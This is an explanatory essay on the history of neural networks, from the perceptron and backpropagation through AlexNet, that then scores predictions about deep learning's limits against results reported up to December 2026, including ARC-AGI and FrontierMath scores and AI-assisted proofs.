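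One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends a signal of −2 to the output unit. With a = b = 1 and t = 0.5, the totals come out right:

| Inputs | Direct signals | From the hidden unit | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

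Rosenblatt's association units could fill this role if one of them received both inputs. Minsky and Papert therefore asked what a perceptron can compute when each association unit is connected to only a small part of the retina. They proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of active points is odd only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. This problem is called parity, and XOR is its smallest case. In the Mark I, Rosenblatt's first physical machine, each association unit was connected to at most 40 of the 400 points, so adding more units of that kind would never have enabled it to compute the parity of the whole retina.

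Their proof about connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece, has the same structure as the XOR argument. It uses a figure in two pieces, with ends so far apart that no association unit receives input from both. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both separates them again. To classify the original figure and the two with one changed end correctly, the perceptron's total must start at or below its threshold, and each change must raise it above the threshold. Making both changes raises the total even further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the resulting figure as connected.

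These theorems apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. About deeper networks, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Researchers already knew that deeper networks could represent XOR. J. K. Hawkins had used XOR as an example in a 1961 review and explained there that nobody had a general way to train the intermediate layers.

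David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. For example, nobody can tell by looking at a newspaper photograph whether it has an odd number of dots. This was a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it didn't help anyone train a deeper network.

### How researchers read the book

Olazaran shows that the main neural network groups were already in trouble before *Perceptrons* appeared, though many people took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Bernard Widrow at Stanford had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several layers. In the mid-1960s he turned to antennas and telephone lines, where his rule for training a single layer worked very well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and moved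 to a symbolic robot project. Rosenblatt kept going on small grants. His last perceptron, Tobermory, was supposed to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

Funding also worked against neural networks. The Office of Naval Research typically gave projects $40,000 to $50,000, while DARPA, then called ARPA, could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Olazaran concludes that the field rejected neural networks through a social process and that the evidence did not compel it to. He is right that a theorem about one layer could not settle what several layers could do. But his approach leaves little room for technical reasons, and the field had a good one, since the researchers who most wanted to train deeper networks had failed. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, still thought decades later that building a large machine back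 then would have been pointless.

In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, had shown "something much less" than the death of neural networks, and that more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do. He also admitted to some hostility toward the networks, partly because he thought they were diverting research money. Minsky had been less apologetic in 1981, when he told an interviewer that the book "put a stop to" a stream of several thousand papers. By then, the lack of a competing theory had started to count as evidence for symbolic AI. Newell and Simon cited it, though it was partly a result of the decision to stop funding neural networks.

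### Backpropagation

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation as a practical way to train deeper networks. Training a hidden unit is difficult because nobody knows what its output should be. Backpropagation calculates the hidden unit's error from the errors of the units that receive its output.

The method needs units that respond smoothly. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually changed nothing, and the training procedure could not tell which direction was better. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units with outputs that rise gradually from 0 to 1. Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when the answer should be 1. In the simplest version of the method, its error signal is

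0.6 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.096.

The first two factors measure how sensitive the unit is to a change in its input, and the last is the size of the error. Now take a hidden unit with an output of 0.5, which feeds this output unit through a weight of 2. Its error signal is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 2 × 0.096 = 0.048.

A hidden unit that feeds several others adds up the errors that come back from all of them. The procedure then adjusts each weight in proportion to both the error of the unit it leads to and the strength of the signal it carries. The same calculation works for any number of layers.

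Rosenblatt had described a "back-propagating" procedure in 1962, but had no theory of how well it would work. Paul Werbos developed an equivalent of the modern method in the 1970s, but could not interest anyone in using it for neural networks. Giving up on the field therefore probably delayed the solution by some years.

The early results could look impressive or feeble. One network needed 2,232 training steps to learn XOR, and another needed 45,200 to learn parity for just four inputs. NETtalk, a network by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg that learned to pronounce English, got 95% of its training text right and 78% of a new passage, but an expert system that had taken years to develop did better.

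Papert denied that faster computers explained the revival, since the influential demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was surely right about a network as small as the one for XOR, so the revival of the 1980s owed more to an idea than to hardware. He also warned that networks "scale very badly", and that results on toy problems gave no assurance about larger ones. The warning was reasonable in 1988, but it proved badly wrong as a forecast. Papert based his doubts about large networks on small ones, much as Dreyfus, whom he had once mocked for it, had judged all computers by small ones.

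Minsky told Olazaran that in the 1960s learning "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials, whereas a million was now "not so bad". Part of what had counted as a failure of the method was therefore a limit on how many trials people could run. But some of the old difficulty remains. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) showed that networks trained with gradient-based methods still struggle to learn parity over many inputs.

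### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how people think, however well they were trained. Their argument relied on a property of thought they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".

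A symbolic system might represent the first sentence as I(a, b, c), where I stands for "introduced" and a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. It builds the sentence from parts, so the same parts and rules also give I(b, c, a). A neural network doesn't have to represent the three people as separate parts, so it might handle one sentence and fail on the other.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress that the challenge was always to explain systematic behavior, not just to produce it with a network. They imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would produce perfect behavior, but it would not explain why everyone who knows one of the sentences knows them all. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain might be a network that implements a symbolic system, but they denied that the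 network description would then explain thought.

Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa concluded that a system can build its representations from parts without being able to recombine them freely. For example, a programmer can write a rule that allows Ann to introduce people but never to be introduced. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that somebody would have to add such a restriction on purpose, and that symbolic systems are systematic by default. That seems right, but the objection to neural networks is then about which theory explains systematicity more naturally, and no longer about what networks can do.

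The behavioral question is still partly open. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small artificial languages, in which some words stood for colored discs and others for operations such as repeating a disc three times. They reported that it combined words in new ways about as systematically as people do. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same model and found that it did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training, and was unsystematic even on many familiar kinds of problem. This is good evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim, but weak evidence about large language models, which are far bigger and are trained on far more varied sentences.

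If human-level AI is defined by performance, Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument matters only if it predicts that networks will fail at some tasks. A network could do every intellectual task as well as people and still be a poor theory of the human mind.

### The second retreat and the ImageNet result

The revival did not last. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple examples but did not scale up to complex problems. Many researchers moved to statistical methods such as decision trees and kernel methods, which compare new cases with known ones. These methods had better mathematical foundations and also gave people a sensible reason to distrust large models. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) explains that such models were prone to overfitting, which means they fitted the training examples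 closely but did worse on new ones.

Neural networks came back for good through a contest in recognizing photographs. The contest supplied about 1.2 million labeled pictures in 1,000 categories, drawn from a collection called ImageNet. A program made five guesses for each new photograph, and the contest counted an error if all five were wrong.

| Entry | Error rate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner | 28.2% | Features designed by people, with a statistical classifier |
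| 2011 winner | 25.8% | Features designed by people, with a statistical classifier |
| 2012 runner-up | 26.2% | Features designed by people, with statistical classifiers |
| 2012 winner (AlexNet) | 15.3% | Deep neural network |
| 2015 winner | 3.6% | Much deeper neural network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It had eight layers of adjustable weights and used backpropagation. Within a few years, almost every serious entrant was using deep networks.

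### Computing power or new ideas?

AlexNet had about 60 million weights, more than 3,000 times as many as NETtalk, which had about 18,000. It learned from over a million photographs, while NETtalk learned from about a thousand words. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. In the 1980s, no computer could have done this in a reasonable time, and no collection of labeled photographs was nearly large enough.

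But AlexNet also contained ideas that NETtalk lacked. Its early layers were convolutional, a design from the 1980s that detects the same small patterns everywhere in the picture. Its units used a simpler response curve that made training several times faster. A newer technique called dropout switched off random units during training, which reduced overfitting.

Two experiments come close to separating these causes. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained large, plain networks without convolution, using ordinary backpropagation. With graphics cards and many artificially distorted training images, they cut the error rate on a standard test of handwritten digits to 0.35%, a record at the time. This suggests that the 1986 method had been badly short of computing power.

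The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did roughly the reverse in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), rebuilding a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and keeping its small training set. Later techniques cut its errors by about 60%, and adding more images then reduced them further. Training took three days in 1989 but about 90 seconds on his laptop. The later techniques clearly helped, but some, such as dropout, need longer training to be useful, which would have been impractical for most people in 1989.

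The best-known argument for relying on computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision kept building their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then leveled off. According to Sutton, search and learning, two general methods that could use more computation, did far better.

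The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that deep learning's favorite success, image recognition, depended on built-in structure, because people had designed convolution to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose the network's design and collect its data. Brooks did not expect computation to keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

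A later experiment suggests how both men could be right. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained image networks without convolution. These networks did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size after learning from about a million pictures, but slightly better after about 300 million. The built-in structure of convolution had made up for a shortage of data, and it mattered less when there was more data. But the new networks were transformers, a design that people had to invent. Sutton's essay is therefore more convincing as advice about which ideas to look for than as a claim that ideas don't matter.

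Algorithmic improvements have mattered a great deal. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation required for a given result halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. It still attributed more of the total improvement to increased computation.

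*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the same period to particular inventions. At small scale, it could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest appeared only in large models, mainly because the advantage of transformers over the earlier kind of language network grows with the amount of computation. This makes it impossible to separate exactly how much of neural networks' return came from ideas and how much from computing power. Some of the best ideas helped little until computers were large enough, and people who tested them on small machines would have had little reason to keep them.

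### When a shortage of resources explains failure

A method that will work only with a million times more computation looks much like a hopeless method until somebody has the computation. Suppose a skeptic in 1995 thinks it equally likely that neural networks would or would not recognize photographs well at a vastly larger scale. Hopeless networks would certainly fail on the computers of 1995, and promising ones would fail there too, with a probability of, say, 95%. After seeing them fail, the skeptic should put the chance that they would work at large scale at

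(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

The failure of neural networks was weak evidence about whether the method could eventually work. It was still an excellent reason not to build a product on them in 1995, and researchers who switched to statistical methods got better results for more than a decade. If they made a mistake, it was to treat a judgment about the computers and data of the time as a judgment about the method.

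Many failed methods would not have succeeded with more resources, though their defenders can always claim otherwise. Rosenblatt's single-layer perceptron needed a way to train hidden units, and a larger budget could have helped only if someone had spent it on finding one. Other methods, such as trying every line of play in chess, improve with more resources, but too slowly to matter.

The excuse that a method failed for lack of resources is more believable if the method had already improved steadily as its resources grew. Deep learning researchers now measure this improvement with scaling laws. Rosenblatt had no comparable evidence, because hardly anyone at the time could afford to train networks of very different sizes. In other cases, such as Lenat's Cyc project, the method got the resources and still fell short.

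## How have predictions about the limits of deep learning fared?

After AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, people began to predict what deep learning would soon do and what it would never do. Enough time has passed to check many of these predictions. It is easy to be stricter with one side than the other, so a fair score needs the same rules for both:

- The forecaster's own wording and date decide whether a prediction was right. If it had no date, what counts is the situation in December 2026.
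- If something happens late, the date was wrong, even if the method works.
- "Deep learning cannot do this yet" is a description. It becomes a prediction only if the writer adds that deep learning never will, or that it will need something else first.
- A prediction stays open until its date arrives, however good or bad it looks.

When AI systems overcome a predicted limit, the cause matters too. It may be scaling alone, an ordinary extension (a new way to train or use a network, such as letting it reason step by step), or an added component (a separate program that does part of the work by other means, such as checking a proof).

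### Marcus's ten limits

In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) listed ten limits of the method and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". He qualified nine of the ten with "thus far", so they described deep learning as it was in January 2018, and they were mostly accurate. He predicted that deep learning would not reach artificial general intelligence without other techniques, especially symbol manipulation.

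Marcus traced many of the limits to a problem he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly, but when given 15 (1111 in binary), they answered 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so nothing in the training had taught the networks to copy the last digit. He concluded that networks can handle new cases that fall between their training examples but not cases outside them.

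| Limit in 2018 | December 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a lot of data | Partly stands: a model can use a new word after one definition, but its training takes trillions of words | Scaling |
| Learns superficially and transfers little | Mostly gone: one model writes code, translates and plays unfamiliar games | Scaling, then training by trial and error |
| Handles nested structure poorly | Mostly gone for sentences and programs | Scaling, with the transformer design |
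| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | Mostly gone | Scaling, then step-by-step reasoning |
| Is not transparent | Stands: researchers can explain only parts of what a large network does | |
| Makes little use of existing knowledge | Mostly gone: models absorb it from text and can look things up | Scaling and search tools |
| Cannot tell causes from correlations | Disputed: models write sensibly about causes, but may be repeating what people wrote | Scaling |
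| Assumes a stable world | Partly stands: a model's weights stop changing after training, but it can look up recent events | Search tools |
| Gives answers that nobody can fully trust | Stands, except where another program can check them | Proof checkers and software tests |
| Is hard to engineer with | Stands: developers cannot guarantee what a model will do in new situations | |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, but Marcus was clearly wrong on several specific points. He wrote that a machine would not learn from any training set how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. He thought questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt lay essentially outside deep learning's scope. Language models have answered questions like these for years. He also saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference" in networks that learn without labels by predicting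 the next frame of a video. Developers got much of that advance by applying the same idea to text, training networks to predict the next word.

A defender could reply that language models still do not go beyond their training, and that developers have extended the training to cover nearly everything people write about. This is hard to rule out by testing models on questions that resemble something on the internet.

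In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT appeared that November and GPT-4 the following March, so the title was wrong as a forecast. Marcus also complained in the essay that language models make things up, which they still do.

Two months after the essay, he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- follow the plot of a film and the characters' motives
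- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus offered Musk a bet on five tasks he predicted AI would not manage, and said he would concede if it managed three. Musk did not take the bet, and all five predictions are still open. The one about proofs now looks doubtful, but the one about cooking looks fairly safe.

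### New combinations of familiar words

Marcus relied partly on an experiment that tested whether networks can recombine what they have learned. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small language of 20,910 commands. A network had to translate each command into a sequence of actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP.

On new commands chosen at random, the best network got 99.8% right. When the training contained only sequences of up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% of the longer ones right. In the hardest test, the training included commands such as "run twice" but showed "jump" only by itself. The best network then got 1.2% of combinations such as "jump twice" right, though a person who had understood the rule would not have needed to see any examples of them. Adding eight combinations with "jump" to the training raised the score to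 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules. They suggested training networks on many related tasks or building in more structure. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that the SCAN test did not always measure the kind of generalization it was meant to. Networks that did well on it did not necessarily do well on the reverse task of recovering a command from the actions. Convolutional networks improved on the original scores, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were unsystematic, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

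In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google largely solved SCAN with a language model. They gave it 14 examples of how to break a command into simpler ones and work through them in order. It got 99.7% of the longer sequences right, versus 16% when they only asked it to reason step by step. The fix was therefore scaling plus an ordinary extension and a small added component, a short script that expanded the repetitions the model wrote in a programming notation.

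Lake and Baroni described the networks of 2017 correctly, but anyone who took their result as a lasting limit on these tasks was proved wrong within five years. The later test was easier in one respect, because the language model had already been trained on text that used "jump" and "twice" in many combinations, whereas Lake and Baroni controlled all of their networks' training data.

### Chollet's puzzles

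François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test in 2019 that is harder to pass from memory. Each puzzle in his ARC series shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, and that each puzzle in the second was solved by at least two untrained people.

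Chollet predicted that scaling up language models would not be enough, and he was right. Scores on the first version of his ARC-AGI benchmark rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only about 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although models had grown enormously. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which the company had trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation. Language models that answer without this reasoning were still doing poorly in March 2026.

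Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the newest results on the later versions, which the ARC Prize Foundation released on December 4.

| Version | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | Above 90% (since December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (contest winner, November 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, spring 2026) | 81.2% in the standard setup; 100% in one that preserves the model's reasoning (December 2026) |

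It is less clear whether Chollet was right that AI needed new ideas. ARC Prize (2025) ranked the invention of reasoning systems alongside that of language models, which would make them a major new idea. But they are still neural networks trained with methods that were well known in 2019. By the broad definition of a paradigm, they are an ordinary extension of deep learning.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, and verdicts based on it can go out of date quickly. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's score of 7.8% "scandalous". Later that month, OpenAI roughly tripled the score without changing the model, by letting it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%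 in the standard setup.

Scores still depend heavily on the setup. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% when it could keep its reasoning. People who play these games remember what they were thinking, so it seems fair to let a machine do the same. The standard setup is better for comparing models.

A high score on one test can also be misleading about overall progress. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model 61 points on a broad index of tests, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

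The results give some support to Marcus's call for symbols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. But the network had learned to use symbols in training, without anyone adding a symbolic reasoner to it.

Others have deliberately combined the two approaches. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a purely symbolic program that solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time per puzzle. Combined with the best neural system of 2025, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either scored alone. A hybrid can therefore help, but systems built around language models have since scored far higher.

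One of these, an entry built on an open language model, reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes this score to many complementary design and training choices. Several agents wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another revised their answers. This is mostly an ordinary extension of current methods, though running the programs is also a kind of symbolic component.

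The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Skeptics can always propose another test after a machine passes the last one. This is reasonable if they publish the test first and accept the result, as Chollet has generally done.

### LeCun and Brooks

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who led AI research at Meta, said in January 2022 that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table. He was wrong. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. People had discussed his example online by then, but models can also handle many variations of it. The improvement probably came mostly from scaling.

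In 2023 he gave a mathematical reason for expecting language models to fail. They produce an answer one word at a time. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and nothing later can bring it back, an answer of n words stays on course with probability

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

If each word has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error, the probability of a correct answer is about 37% for 1,000 words and 0.005% for 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that a model can't recover from an error turned out to be wrong. Reasoning models often notice a mistake, go back and try something else, so longer answers can be more reliable than short ones. LeCun also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use models that work this way. That prediction runs until 2028, but it looks unlikely to come true.

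On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of predictions with dates attached. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one with fixed stops and limited hours. Waymo opened a service in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, but no company charged for driverless rides in San Francisco until Cruise did in June 2022. Brooks was right, and his forecast was more accurate than most of the industry's.

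He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later counted large language models as that thing. But they use deep learning, so nothing has yet fulfilled the prediction as he originally worded it, though a year remains.

### What the optimists promised

People who expected rapid progress made many dated claims as well.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Result |
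|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google (2012) | Ordinary people will have access to driverless cars | 2017 | Wrong: the first public service opened in 2020, in one area |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2016) | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, Tesla (2016) | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk (2019) | A million Teslas will be able to work as driverless taxis | 2020 | Wrong |
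| Elon Musk (2024) | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (January 2025) | AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | 2025 | Mostly wrong, though he wrote "may" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (March 2025) | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |

Hinton predicted that neural networks would outperform radiologists, and told his audience that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but his prediction was about performance, not jobs. The prediction was wrong too. By 2021 networks had matched specialists on some findings, but nobody had shown that they were better across the range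 of scans a radiologist reads, because people had tested them on only part of the job, as with MYCIN.

Hinton also underestimated backpropagation, which developers still use to train the leading models. According to Marcus, Hinton said in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of the algorithm, which he had helped to introduce, and that progress would probably need entirely new methods.

The driverless-car forecasts repeatedly missed their dates, but Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. They cannot yet go everywhere a human driver can. Amodei's forecast was much closer. In October 2025 he said Claude was writing about 90% of the code in many teams at Anthropic, but his forecast had not been limited to Anthropic.

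AI Forecast Ledger counts one hit among the five forecasts it has settled. Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet that an AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so that year. Calling this a hit is generous, because both sides of the bet thought it unlikely. Yudkowsky had put the chance at a little over 16%, and his opponent, Paul Christiano, had put it below 8%.

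### Forecasters compared

The site deliberately follows the "loudest" predictions and checks its verdicts with AI models, so its rate of one hit in five is limited evidence that optimists usually exaggerate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes a broader comparison and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the arrival of AGI, looked back over 18 months at his own forecasts and those of AI experts, company leaders, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

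| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes people | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

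According to Todd, the superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or total economic output by now.

Todd attributes part of his own error to the way test scores rise. A system that goes from 2% to 4% seems to have barely improved, but the same rate of progress would take it from 10% to nearly 20%. More exactly, scores like these often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of success grow by a constant factor. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by about 2.04, which would also take a score from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. People who forecast by adding a few points a year will therefore guess far too low in the middle of the curve.

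Todd's conclusion calls for some caution. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so it suits him to find that others were too cautious. He chose the measures himself, and several are tests on which companies compete. He also compared forecasts without a common scoring formula. But he published his own bad misses, and for three of his five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he had given. The other two results were much higher.

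Forecasters often underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026, but not always. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, close to the actual 40.7%. The median forecast was also fairly close on most other tests, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-run questions in a 2022 tournament, though these questions covered many subjects besides AI.

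### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest recent test, because the problems are hard and the answers are easy to mark. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, added a fourth and hardest tier of research-level problems to its FrontierMath benchmark. The best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that the model solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved later that month.

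The FrontierMath result extends well into new mathematics, although the benchmark alone left room for doubt, because its problems have answers that somebody already knows and OpenAI paid for many of them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof by its models that seems to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Todd wrote in October that the proof had yet to be formally validated, which could take several years. He notes that the median AI researcher in a survey at the end of 2024 had expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Marcus had dismissed a more optimistic forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy".

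The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, the function is zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. If this is true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that count would be off by at most about 1.1 million. A similar limit would apply to all larger numbers.

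Levent Alpöge guided the approach, but by his own account Claude was far ahead of him near the end. They produced a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that result and a shorter, 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

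This contradicts much of what skeptics expected of deep learning, including LeCun's argument that errors must pile up in long answers, but it fits another part of their case fairly well. Lean is a symbolic program with explicit rules, and it supplied the reliability that language models lack. Marcus had called for combining neural networks with symbols, which worked here. But he had expected symbolic systems to do the inference, whereas here the network found the argument and Lean checked it.

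Epoch AI has moved on to problems without known answers. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes Epoch's newer test, which consists of 68 significant problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to subjects where checking is slow or impossible. Developers can reward a model for millions of correct proofs, but nobody can check millions of business strategies or medical treatments that way.

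### The limits that remain

Robotics is furthest behind, partly because robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from and their mistakes can break things. In 2018 Marcus proposed that a robot should assemble items such as tents and IKEA shelves from the instructions, without vast amounts of trial and error. No robot is known to do this reliably in an ordinary home. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen before. This was a real advance, but the robot often made mistakes. Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. That prediction is still open, but it looks reasonable.

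Today's models also learn very little after training. The ARC entry that Frieder describes wrote confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts into files while it played a game, but its weights did not change. This ordinary extension of current methods works surprisingly well. But notes probably store facts and rules better than skills, and an employee who had to relearn the job from notes every morning would be at a disadvantage.

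Deep learning still needs far more data than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many. Small networks can learn from much less data, at least on puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, another small model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. That is quick progress, but systems built on large language models still score much higher.

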